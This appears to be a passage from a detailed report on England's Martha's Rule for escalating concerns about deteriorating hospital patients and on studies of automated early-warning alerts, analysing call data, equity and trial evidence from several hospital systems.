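Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning a nurse or an assistant to take each patient's observations, and recording how many patients each nurse has. They could ask the responsible nurse about the patient's colour, breathing, behaviour and recent changes, and compare the answers with an independent examination. If nurses missed more when assistants took the observations, delegation would be part of the problem. If they missed more only on short-staffed shifts, the hospital would probably do better to hire nurses than to change the score. To measure the effect of the score itself, the researchers would also have to hide it from some nurses, while someone else watched for triggers so that no patient went without help.

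## Martha's Rule and calls by patients and families

If a grey, breathless man with a NEWS2 of 3 stops talking to his wife, she might well notice the change before his nurse does, because she knows how he usually behaves. In English hospitals that have introduced Martha's Rule, she can ring for a review herself if the ward staff do not act on her worry.

### The death of Martha Mills

Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bicycle in 2021 and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis under the care of King's College Hospital in south London and died. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, raised concerns several times but staff did not listen, according to Newswav's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals*. Merope Mills has said she told a doctor she was afraid Martha would go into septic shock over a bank holiday weekend. When Martha developed a rash, doctors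 attributed it to a drug reaction.

A coroner ruled in 2022 that Martha would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care sooner, as Goodlede's *Martha's Rule rolled out at every A&E department in England* reports. (NHS England's *Martha’s Rule*, the programme's main page, dates the ruling to 2023, which is probably a slip.)

England's Patient Safety Commissioner called the case an example of "epistemic injustice", meaning that staff gave the parents' knowledge less weight than it deserved. The encyclopaedia entry *Martha's Rule* quotes the commissioner as writing that this knowledge was "not believed", "undervalued" or "not understood". A telephone line helps most with the first two problems, because the family can give the same information to somebody new. It helps less with the third unless the person who answers asks good questions.

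Merope Mills's *Guardian* article about the case drew a large public response, and the think tank Demos asked both parents to work on a patient safety proposal. Health workers in Australia had told Merope Mills about Ryan's Rule, a similar process in Queensland. The NHS began introducing Martha's Rule at 143 hospital sites in May 2024.

### What the rule requires

Martha's Rule has three parts:

- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they are feeling and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers in a structured way.
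- Any member of staff can ask for a review by a different team at any time, if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding to their concern.
- Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review, and the hospital must advertise how.

Relatives are expected to speak to the ward team first. If they are still worried, they can ring the hospital's own Martha's Rule number, shown on posters and the hospital's website. There is no national number. A critical care outreach team or practitioner usually carries out the review, according to Medical Independent, an Irish medical newspaper. The reviewer may advise the ward to carry on as before, change the treatment, or arrange a move to intensive care. If the problem is something else, such as a delayed scan or confusion over discharge, the reviewer can pass it to whoever can deal with it.

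NHS England says Martha's Rule is not a right to a second opinion, though news reports often call it that. A second opinion is another professional's view of a diagnosis or treatment plan, whereas a Martha's Rule review assesses whether the patient is getting worse now. An outreach nurse is therefore the wrong person to settle a family's disagreement with a surgeon's plan for a stable patient.

Martha's Rule supplements the early-warning score. Its second part overlaps with the worry criterion, but is meant for a nurse who has already raised the concern without result.

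NHS England's *Martha’s Rule: core standards* lets hospitals choose their own tools and staff roles, but the standard NHS contract requires every NHS trust to have all three parts of the rule in place by 31 March 2027. In June 2026 the government extended the rule to maternity care, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

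### What happened after 16,160 calls

Hospitals received 16,160 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and May 2026, according to NHS England. Reviewers judged that 4,986 of them (31%) concerned acute deterioration, and 2,965 of these (18% of all calls) led to a change in treatment. After 664 of those 2,965 calls (4% of all calls), the patient moved to a higher level of care or a specialist centre or ward, or was referred to a specialist.

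Staff dealt with clinical problems such as late drugs or investigations after 4,208 of the other calls, and with poor communication or discharge planning after 4,107.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) has figures for each kind of caller, up to two months earlier:

| Caller | Calls | Concerned acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
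| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff were twice as likely as families to be calling about deterioration, as one would expect given their training. But families made so many more calls that their calls accounted for 65% of the deteriorations. The 1,153 calls in which staff were right about deterioration are worrying because the callers felt they had to go around the patient's own team to get help.

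The 29% share of correct Martha's Rule calls is not directly comparable with the 2% positive predictive value of a NEWS2 trigger of 5 in Birmingham. The Birmingham study counted only deaths and intensive care admissions, whereas a Martha's Rule call counts as correct if the reviewer classes the problem as acute deterioration. In 42% of those cases, the reviewer gave advice and changed nothing.

#### The daily question

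Asking patients how they feel has received less attention than the telephone line, although it could reach many more people. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had asked in 78% of the cases that led to a deterioration call. In the other 22%, nobody had asked or the hospital did not know whether anyone had. Where staff had asked, the patient's answer was the reason for the call in 448 cases, and 80% of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment.

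These numbers probably understate the question's effect. If a patient says she feels worse and her nurse fetches the ward doctor, the system has worked without anyone needing to ring the Martha's Rule number.

### Calls when the score had not triggered

Since June 2025, hospitals have recorded whether the patient's last early-warning score before the call would have triggered a review anyway. By March 2026 they had a score for 2,255 deterioration calls:

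| Result of the call | Score would have triggered | Score would not have triggered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transfer or specialist referral | 90 (21%) | 254 (14%) |
| Other change in treatment | 270 (62%) | 994 (55%) |
| Advice only | 79 (18%) | 568 (31%) |
| Total | 439 | 1,816 |

In 81% of cases the score had not reached the trigger. In NHS England's figures to May 2026, the share was 82%. Both percentages combine calls from families, patients and staff, and NHS England does not publish one for families alone. Among family calls about a real deterioration, the share was probably at least 70%. If families made 65% of these calls, as they did over the whole period, they made about 1,465 and other callers made about 790. Even if none of the patients the other callers rang about had reached the trigger, about 1,025 of the family calls must also have been about patients who had not reached it.

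NHS England concludes that Martha's Rule identifies patients who need treatment but whom the early-warning score would have missed. That is fair at the time of the call, but some of those patients would have reached the trigger at their next set of observations. The share of patients whose score would have triggered a response rose from 19% at the time of the call to 23% by the time of the review.

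The scheme's design also partly explains the high share. When a score triggers a response, someone should already be coming, so the family has less reason to call. And the figures count only triggers for the hospital's standard escalation process, usually a review by the outreach team. In a hospital that sends the outreach team only at a NEWS2 of 7, a patient who scores 5 and should see a ward doctor might count as not having triggered.

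The 439 patients in the other column had scores that did require a review, yet somebody still felt that nobody was responding. A few may have had a doctor on the way. But 82% of these calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment, a higher proportion than when the score was reassuring, so most of the patients cannot already have been getting all the care they needed. For them, the call made up for a failure to escalate or a poor response, and improving the scoring system would not have helped.

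Calls reach only a small fraction of the patients whom scores miss. Over ten months, 1,248 calls, about six per hospital site, led to a change of treatment or a transfer for a patient whose score had not triggered a response. At one large hospital in Birmingham, Pankhurst and colleagues counted 312 deaths and intensive care admissions after a first daily score below 5 in less than a year. Some of those patients must have reached the trigger later the same day, and many sites had Martha's Rule on only some wards, but neither seems enough to explain so large a gap.

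### What "lives saved" rests on

When the NHS announced the national rollout in September 2025, the headline of BBC News' *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* credited the rule with saving hundreds of lives, but the article reports 241 "potentially life-saving interventions". NHS England says more cautiously that early evidence suggests the rule is saving lives, though its *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) makes the claim without that qualification and reports 446 potentially life-saving interventions.

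That number appears to come from the same broad category as the 664 transfers. By March 2026 the category contained 574 calls, of which only 200 led to a transfer to intensive care or a high-dependency unit. Another 203 led to a specialist's involvement or a move to a specialist ward. A specialist referral can save a life, but most do not. Hospitals had recorded another 78 calls as "other".

Even for patients who went to intensive care, the count shows only that a transfer followed a call. In an invented example, 100 patients move to intensive care after their families call, and ward staff would have moved 60 of them within the hour anyway. Of the other 40, eight would have died if they had moved later, and six die despite moving sooner. The rule has saved two lives, but all 100 transfers count as potentially life-saving. The true number of lives saved per 100 transfers could be much higher.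 Martha Mills's case shows that an earlier transfer can determine whether a patient survives, but nobody can tell how often it does without a comparison group.

Martha's Rule began at 143 sites about a year before the rest, so researchers could check whether deaths or cardiac arrests fell faster at those sites during that year. But the early sites had volunteered, and according to Medical Independent they already had outreach teams available day and night, so they may have been improving faster anyway. The calls are also so rare that a benefit would be hard to detect in a hospital's total deaths. The time from the first sign of deterioration to intensive care might be a better measure, because the rule is supposed to work by shortening that delay.

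Two independent evaluations are under way or nearly finished. The first, described in the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes' *Martha’s Rule in Action* (2026), studied three hospital trusts, surveyed the public and reviewed earlier research to find out what helps and hinders the rule's introduction. It has already influenced the national standards. The second is a larger study of the rule's effects. Its description, the NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, treats it as an open question whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients.

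### The extension to emergency departments

NHS England wrote to hospitals on 21 September 2026 about plans to introduce the rule in every emergency department in England, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Implementation of Martha’s Rule in emergency departments* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) gives March 2028 as the deadline and reports that the line will also cover waiting rooms.

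The decision followed a pilot in seven trusts that ended in March 2026. Goodlede, summarizing a BBC report, describes an eight-month trial in which 69 calls led to urgent reviews. Some patients went straight to surgery or intensive care, but neither account gives the number of these patients or how many of the 69 calls were about patients who were deteriorating. Healthcare Today reports that the rule worked alongside existing procedures and needed no extra clinical staff.

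That is only partly reassuring, because 69 calls is little more than one per trust per month, which any department could handle. The pilot does not show what would happen if most people in a crowded waiting room knew the number to call.

The case for the extension is still reasonable. A patient in a waiting room may go a long time between sets of observations, and no nurse there has known the patient for days, so a relative may be the only person able to notice a change. But the patient and relative are also likely to be upset about the wait. Whoever answers the call will have to distinguish "she has been here for seven hours" from "she was talking when we arrived and now she isn't", and a frightened caller may say both at once.

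### Similar schemes

Ryan's Rule is named after Ryan Saunders, a small boy who died in Queensland in 2007. Families there first speak to a nurse or doctor, then to the nurse in charge. If they are still worried, they call a statewide phone line and ask for a clinical review. Condition H (for "help") began at a hospital in Pittsburgh in 2005 and lets patients and relatives summon a response team directly. Call 4 Concern, which started in Reading, England, connects patients and relatives to the critical care outreach team and is the closest model for Martha's Rule.

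A statewide line is more independent because the person who answers does not work alongside the staff the family is complaining about. A hospital's own outreach nurse can be at the bedside within minutes, but may find it harder to contradict colleagues. Condition H brings the most help at once, so a mistaken call ties up the most staff.

The three schemes are hard to rank by their results, because the number of calls depends on how many patients a scheme covers and how well the hospital advertises it, and services differ in which calls they count. The outreach team at one English hospital has run such a service for about six years, originally under the name Call for Concern. The service typically received five to ten calls a month before it joined the national programme. Martha's Rule sites averaged between five and six calls each in March 2026.

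Wales planned to introduce Call4Concern by the end of 2026, according to Social Care Today's *Martha’s rule implemented across all acute hospitals in England* (2025). Goodlede reports that Scotland has begun using Martha's Rule and that Northern Ireland is considering it.

### Calls about other things

An anonymous outreach nurse describes that Call for Concern service in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026). In the early years, the nurse writes, most callers were relatives or friends who feared that the patient was getting worse or that important care had stalled. Now that many more people have heard of Martha's Rule, the team takes more calls about complaints, waiting times and other matters it cannot resolve. The nurse still thinks the rule is valuable, but wants hospitals to explain its purpose more clearly, give people somewhere else to take other problems, and support the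 staff who handle difficult calls.

Data from one London trust fit this account. Imperial College Health Partners' *Embedding Martha's Rule at LNWUH* reports that London North West University Healthcare received more than 250 calls in 2025 and classed 74% of them as non-clinical. Nationally, up to March 2026, about 43% of calls concerned neither deterioration nor another clinical problem. The trust's share may be higher because it defines "non-clinical" more broadly, or because hospitals differ a great deal.

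"Misuse" is too strong a word for most of these calls. Families who cannot find out why a scan has not happened do not know whether the delay is dangerous, so they have a sensible reason to call. Merope Mills has said that people are not overusing the process, and the totals support this. Hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026, while the country has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month. Based on the Birmingham figures, a NEWS2 trigger of 5 would, by comparison, produce about 190 alerts a day in a single hospital with 500 inpatients.

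The number of calls is a poor measure of the burden, though. A nurse can dismiss an alert in seconds, but an angry relative may need an hour, during which the outreach nurse is not seeing the patients whose scores have triggered. Calls are also increasing, and Healthcare Today reports 1,678 in July 2026, the most in any month so far. If the share about complaints grows as well, outreach teams could start to expect false alarms from Martha's Rule calls, which would recreate alert fatigue in the service meant to catch what the other alerts miss. A call handler who redirects complaints and sends every clinical worry to the outreach team might prevent this, provided the handler never tries to judge over the telephone whether a patient is ill.

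### Who rings and who doesn't

A right to ring helps only people who know about it and feel able to use it. One might therefore expect the calls to come mainly from better-off families, but the deterioration calls show the reverse. NHS England compared them with all hospital care in 2024–25:

| Patient group | Share of hospital care | Share of deterioration calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 21.3% | 25.8% |
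| Least deprived fifth of areas | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| White | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Asian or Asian British | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Black or Black British | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Other ethnic groups | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Aged 0–15 | 9.2% | 6.7% |

Poorer patients may deteriorate more often, or the hospitals that adopted the rule early may serve poorer areas. Knowing about the rule in advance may also matter less than seeing a poster on the ward. The differences by ethnicity are small, and NHS England counts only those for White patients and "other ethnic groups" as statistically significant. Children account for fewer of the calls than expected, possibly because parents at the bedside find it easier to get the ward's attention.

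These comparisons have a serious gap because hospitals record a patient's background only when the reviewer decides that the call concerned acute deterioration. If reviewers take fluent, confident callers more seriously, the people they turn away will be missing from the comparisons. Recording the patient's background for every call would show whether some groups' worries are more likely to be classed as a communication problem.

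Language is even harder to assess, because NHS England has no figure for all hospital patients to compare with the 84 of 2,386 deterioration calls (4%) that were about patients whose recorded language was not English. A relative who speaks little English has to describe a subtle change to a stranger over the telephone, after failing to make staff understand in person. No one appears to have measured relatives' confidence, which may matter as much. Martha's parents were articulate, and one was a newspaper editor, but they still could not get staff to act.

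Martha's Rule gives the least protection to patients without visitors. Families and carers made 72% of all calls, and patients made only 14%. Someone who is drowsy, confused or struggling for breath is unlikely to look up a number and ring it, so patients who are alone depend on staff to ask each day how they feel and to listen to the answer.

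## Who receives the alert, and whether patients do better

A drowsy patient with no visitors cannot ring the Martha's Rule number, but software can send an alert if his record suggests he is getting worse. The hospital's choice of who receives the alert determines who can stop it from leading to a bedside visit, and whose other patients wait while someone responds.

### Four routes for an alert

| Route | What the software does | What it leaves to human judgement |
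|---|---|---|
| A number or icon on a screen | Shows the score in the record without interrupting anyone | Whether to look, whether to examine the patient, and whom to call |
| A message to the ward nurse or doctor | Interrupts someone who already looks after the patient | Whether to go to the bedside, treat the patient or call the response team |
| Remote nurses | Alerts a nurse outside the ward, who reads the record and contacts the hospital | What the record suggests, and then what bedside staff should do |
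| A message to the response team | Alerts the team's own phone | Whether to visit and what to do there, though ward staff cannot stop the alert |

The argument for alerting the response team directly is that most failures happen before the team hears about the patient. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes all of these failures to relying on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. In the earlier example, a direct message would cut the chain from five people to one and raise the feverish man's chance of being seen by the team from 59% to 90%.

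But those four people also stop unnecessary calls. A ward nurse may know that a patient's pulse is fast because he has just walked back from the toilet. The response team would have to ring or visit to find that out. *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations of machine learning-based interventions*, an editorial, adds that alerts draw resources away from other patients.

### Early trials with no clear benefit

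The MERIT trial (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team or to continue as before. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions did not differ significantly between the groups. Ward staff had to notice a trigger and call the team, and they often did not, so the trial could not show what a team would achieve if it reached every patient who met the calling criteria. *Evaluation of the five-year operation period of a rapid response team* describes the wider evidence on response systems as conflicting.

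Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested whether automatic alerts helped patients. Both used an index that Washington University researchers had built from 36 items in the hospital's records. In *A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), the software paged the charge nurse on four of eight wards, chosen at random, and the nurse was supposed to examine the patient and call a doctor or the response team. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the software alerted the response team's nurse for a randomly chosen half of the patients who triggered an alert. In both trials, the software hid the comparison patients' alerts from staff.

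| Patients who triggered | Charge nurse: alert sent | Charge nurse: alert hidden | Response team: alert sent | Response team: alert hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number | 1,194 | 1,159 | 286 | 285 |
| Moved to intensive care | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.1% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

Sending alerts to charge nurses or to a dedicated response nurse made no detectable difference to transfers or deaths. Bailey and colleagues did not check whether the charge nurses called anyone, so the alerts may have failed because nobody acted on them. That explanation is less likely in the later trial, where the response nurse had no other duties and had to respond within 20 minutes.

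The comparison patients in the later trial were already getting a fair amount of help. Ward staff called the response team for 16.5% of them within a day of the hidden alert, and calls from these wards had risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. The two groups also shared wards, so a response nurse visiting a patient in one group could notice a patient in the other. Patients whose alerts reached the team went home after an average of 8.4 days, compared with 9.4 for the comparison patients, but the trial measured several outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance.

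Studies of simpler scores have been no more encouraging. According to *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, one meta-analysis found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced early-warning scores, but most of its studies were not randomised. Randomised studies show no clear fall in unplanned intensive care admissions. Torvik and colleagues cite a 2019 review's warning that early-warning scores might harm care if they did not perform as expected.

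Automating the score does not help patients if staff disregard it. At Duke University, an automated version of NEWS changed neither intensive care admissions nor hospital deaths, and nurses largely ignored it, according to a summary in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Duke has since built a model that pages staff when a patient's predicted risk passes a threshold, but DIHI, its health innovation institute, says the hospitals are still adjusting how they use it.

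### An icon that staff could ignore

To avoid alert fatigue, the University of Minnesota tried the least intrusive kind of alert on a 30-bed intermediate care unit, where patients need closer monitoring than on an ordinary ward. It showed the Epic Deterioration Index as coloured icons on a patient list, and the charge nurse was supposed to examine any patient whose icon signalled high risk. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) compared 156 high-risk patients from the 111 days before the change with 145 from the 111 days after.

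Charge nurses acknowledged the alert in 18.6% of cases. *Enhancing in-Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index*, a conference poster by Willis, Beacom and colleagues on the same pilot, reports that when nurses documented anything after an alert, they typically did so nearly 12 hours later. Most of the 14 nurses surveyed wanted a pop-up, and all who answered wanted the score somewhere else in the record.

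A pop-up might have drawn more attention to the alerts but would not have made them earlier. Doctors and other prescribers had typically acted about eight hours before the alert in the first period and six hours before it in the second. Deaths did not change significantly (10.3% before and 13.1% after), but the study had too few patients to detect anything other than a very large effect. A passive display may still work with a different model or on a different ward, since the CONCERN trial reported fewer deaths with an icon that required no response.

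### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, chose to send alerts to specially trained nurses who work remotely, and not to show the risk scores to ward staff. Its software, the Advance Alert Monitor, estimates every hour the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It alerts a remote nurse when the risk reaches 8%, which produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

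The remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts the hospital's response nurse, who has no regular patients. The response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who can start treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The doctor can also decide that the patient needs nothing more, but only after someone has assessed them. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure staff complete the process.

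Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019, after a pilot at the other two. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who triggered at hospitals where it was running with patients who would have triggered at hospitals where it was not:

| | Programme running | Not yet running | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital stays | 15,487 | 28,462 | |
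| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |

The researchers estimate that the programme prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, including those who never triggered an alert. At about 153,000 hospital stays a year, that would be roughly 460 deaths prevented annually, although the paper gives 520.

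The staggered start makes this much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general improvement in care would also have reached hospitals still waiting for the programme. However, Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals. Among patients who never triggered an alert, the risk of death barely changed (relative risk 0.97), as one would expect if the alerts were saving lives. But their intensive care admissions fell by 6%, compared with 9% among patients who did trigger one, so much of the 9% fall probably had another cause.

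The study's handling of missing data probably exaggerated the benefit a little. It counted patients with incomplete follow-up as alive, and follow-up seems to have stopped when the study ended in February 2019. Some patients who triggered an alert that month may have died within 30 days without being counted. Every hospital had the programme by then, so any missed deaths would have lowered only the programme's death rate. But probably only about 7% of the programme's patients triggered an alert that month, too few to explain a 16% reduction in deaths.

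How the programme worked is less clear. Escobar and colleagues found no important differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or decisions about resuscitation. Treatment may have started sooner without becoming more common, but they could not establish exactly when clinicians acted. They also could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. They did find that fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care, which is worthwhile even if it does not prolong life.

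The St Louis trials do not contradict Kaiser's result, because the one that alerted the response team (Kollef and colleagues) had only 571 patients, far too few to detect an effect of this size. A trial would need about 14,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 16% reduction in hospital deaths, from 7.7% to 6.5%.

Kaiser's approach would be expensive for a single hospital to copy, because Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals. The approach also required response nurses on duty day and night at each hospital.

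### Mount Sinai's two-level alerts

Software at the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York alerted either the patient's own team or the response team, depending on how likely the patient was to deteriorate. Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) compared 1,488 patients on units that received the alerts with 1,252 on units that did not. The study included only four units, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

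The alerts were expected to reduce escalations, but there were 12.3 escalations per 1,000 patient-days with alerts and 11.3 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 43% higher with alerts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Because the adjustment changed the result so much, the finding depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right.

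Fewer patients died in hospital or within 30 days with alerts (7% compared with 9.3%). The adjusted reduction was 24%, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 42%. Patients on the alert units were also more likely to receive drugs for the heart and circulation (16.1% compared with 11.3%), so earlier treatment could plausibly explain the lower death rate. But with only four units, one unusually good team of nurses could have produced much of the difference. The COVID-19 pandemic also ended the study early.

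According to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, the hospital later simplified the system on its step-down units, which care for patients who need close monitoring but not intensive care. Each day, intensive care doctors now visit the 15 patients with the highest scores. This fixes the team's workload in advance and guarantees those patients a visit even if nobody on the unit is worried. A patient who ranks sixteenth, or who gets worse after the visit, still depends on the unit's staff to call the team.

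### Just above and just below the trigger at Stanford

Stanford began using the Epic index on a general medical unit in January 2021 and later added three more units. When a patient's score reaches 65, the software alerts both the nurse and the doctor. They are supposed to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes, and consider what might prevent deterioration. They don't have to give any particular treatment. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the programme's protocol, explains that Stanford's nurses spend most of the day on one unit while its doctors move between many, so the two may not otherwise discuss the patient promptly.

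Patients who trigger are sicker than those who do not, so comparing the two groups directly would make the alerts look harmful. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, avoided this with a regression-discontinuity design. A patient whose highest score is 64.8 is probably about as ill as one whose highest score is 65.2, but staff receive an alert only for the patient at 65.2. The researchers worked in four steps:

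1. They took each patient's highest score before any escalation or death.
2. They kept the patients within seven points of the trigger, 963 of the 9,938 admitted to the units.
3. They fitted one line showing how the escalation rate changed with the score below 65 and another for scores of 65 or more, giving most weight to patients closest to the trigger.
4. They measured the gap between the two lines at 65.

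*Effect at the trigger = escalation rate at 65 on the line for alerted patients − escalation rate at 65 on the line for the others*

In an invented example, the line for patients without alerts reaches 35% at a score of 65, and the line for patients with alerts starts there at 25%, so the estimated effect is a fall of 10 percentage points.

Escalations, defined as response team calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests, fell by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Patients' age and other illnesses did not jump at a score of 65, which supports the assumption that patients on either side were alike. There was also no significant jump in escalations on units without the programme, or before it started. Nurses are unlikely to have deliberately held scores just below 65, because although they can choose to record a pulse of 99, they cannot easily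 work out how to keep Epic's score at 64.

However, the finding depends on which patients and outcomes the analysis includes. When the researchers included patients whose scores were more than nine points from the trigger, the confidence interval included no effect. When they counted deaths as well as escalations, the estimated fall shrank to 7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. For deaths alone, the estimate was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6.

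#### Why the estimate applies only near 65

The method compares similar patients with and without alerts, who exist only near the trigger. Staff receive an alert for every eligible patient with a score of 85 and for none with a score of 40, so neither group has a comparison. Of the 771 patients who reached the trigger, 421 (more than half) had a highest score outside the seven-point range, so the study provides no direct estimate for them.

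The effect could well be smaller at other scores. Staff probably already know that a patient with a score of 85 is very ill, and a patient at 40 may have little deterioration to prevent. A hospital therefore cannot assume that lowering its trigger to 50 would prevent escalations at the same rate. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving the trigger and repeating the analysis, which would measure the effect at each new value.

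### Deaths after the rollout at RWJBarnabas

At RWJBarnabas Health, a score above 60 on the same index alerts the response team. The health system piloted these alerts at its academic hospital and then introduced them at ten others. The results, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, cover 23,132 high-risk patients (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

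The reported 18% reduction is in the risk-adjusted odds of death, which is not the same as 18% fewer deaths. An 18% reduction in odds would lower the original death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so differences in the patients' measured risk seem to account for about a quarter of the apparent improvement. The patients may also have differed in ways that the records did not capture.

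#### What else changed

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of anything else that improved in the meantime. RWJBarnabas's announcement does not give the dates of the two periods, which matter because mortality would have been unusually high in a first period that included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. A comparison with similar wards that had no alerts would help. Researchers in Toronto made this comparison when they evaluated a system called CHARTwatch, using 8,470 admissions to other medical wards, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

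The response teams also changed. *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026) reports that, according to study co-author Andy Anderson, the project had shown the need to standardise the teams and have a full one available at all hours. Those changes might have reduced deaths even without new software. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts, so Pennic goes too far in writing that the study "proved" that the alerts drove the reduction.

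The extra team calls cannot easily explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more had a call. At the original death rate, fewer than three of those 12 would have died, so even preventing all of those deaths would not quite account for the adjusted reduction. Either the extra calls went to patients at much higher risk than average, or the teams also reached other patients sooner, or something besides the calls prevented deaths.

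#### Choosing patients by their score

The study included patients whose scores had passed 60, and the rollout could have changed which patients reached that threshold. If staff began taking observations more often, the software would have had more chances to catch a brief abnormality in someone who was not very ill. Suppose 1,000 patients pass 60 before the rollout and 231 die. Afterwards, more frequent observations add 240 patients with mild problems, none of whom die. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, although the number of deaths is unchanged.

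The bias could also go the other way. If nurses see a score of 50, start treatment and keep the score from reaching 60, those patients are left out of the study, and the patients who remain are sicker. The researchers could check for bias in either direction by reporting how many patients per 1,000 admissions passed 60 in each period, and whether deaths fell among all ward patients.

Counting only hospital deaths can also mislead, because a response team may help a dying patient decide to go home or to a hospice. That could be the right choice, but the count would then miss the death. Kaiser's study avoided this problem by counting deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened.

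#### Similar results elsewhere

Smaller studies of alerts to response teams have also reported improvements, mostly by comparing periods before and after the alerts were introduced. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) report on a British hospital whose system relayed abnormal vital signs to the team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 to 147 (8.1% to 6.5% of patients). In *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) report that resuscitations at a Saudi hospital fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days after a wireless network began sending scores to the team. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, found that automatic activation brought the team sooner.

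The agreement between these studies is encouraging, but none of them made a randomised comparison. An American study summarised in *Predicting Patient Deterioration* shows why that matters. After two wards introduced pager alerts, deaths fell on one and did not change on the other, so a study of the first ward alone would have reported a success.

### When fewer calls and more calls can both be good

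Stanford's study counted a response team call as a bad outcome and found fewer escalations. RWJBarnabas reported many more calls and fewer deaths. Both results can be right because the alerts went to different people. At Stanford, they went to the ward nurse and doctor, who could treat the patient early enough to make a call unnecessary. At RWJBarnabas, the alert was meant to bring the team, so more calls were a sign that the system was working as planned.

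Calls also differ in what prompts them. In this invented example, 100 patients reach the trigger:

| | No alerts | Alert to the ward | Alert to the response team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team visits during a crisis | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Team visits before any crisis | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| All team visits | 25 | 15 | 37 |

Both kinds of alert prevent ten crises, but one reduces the total number of visits and the other increases it. The total could also be misleading, because visits might fall if ward staff feel reassured after their discussion and wait too long, or rise if the team sees patients who never needed a visit.

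Transfers to intensive care are just as ambiguous. A transfer may mean that treatment on the ward failed or that somebody recognised the danger in time. Kollef and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own trial and suggested deaths from any cause within 30 days as a better measure. Mount Sinai's researchers set out to reduce escalations, yet the hospital's publicity presented the 43% increase as good news. The increase may have been good, since deaths fell, but researchers cannot test whether alerts work if they can count either result as a success. They should decide in advance which calls and transfers they want to prevent, and count early assessments separately from emergencies.

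### Newer randomised trials

CONCERN appears to be the only large randomised trial of an automated deterioration warning to have reported results in 2025 or 2026. No randomised trial seems to have reported whether the Epic index reduces deaths.

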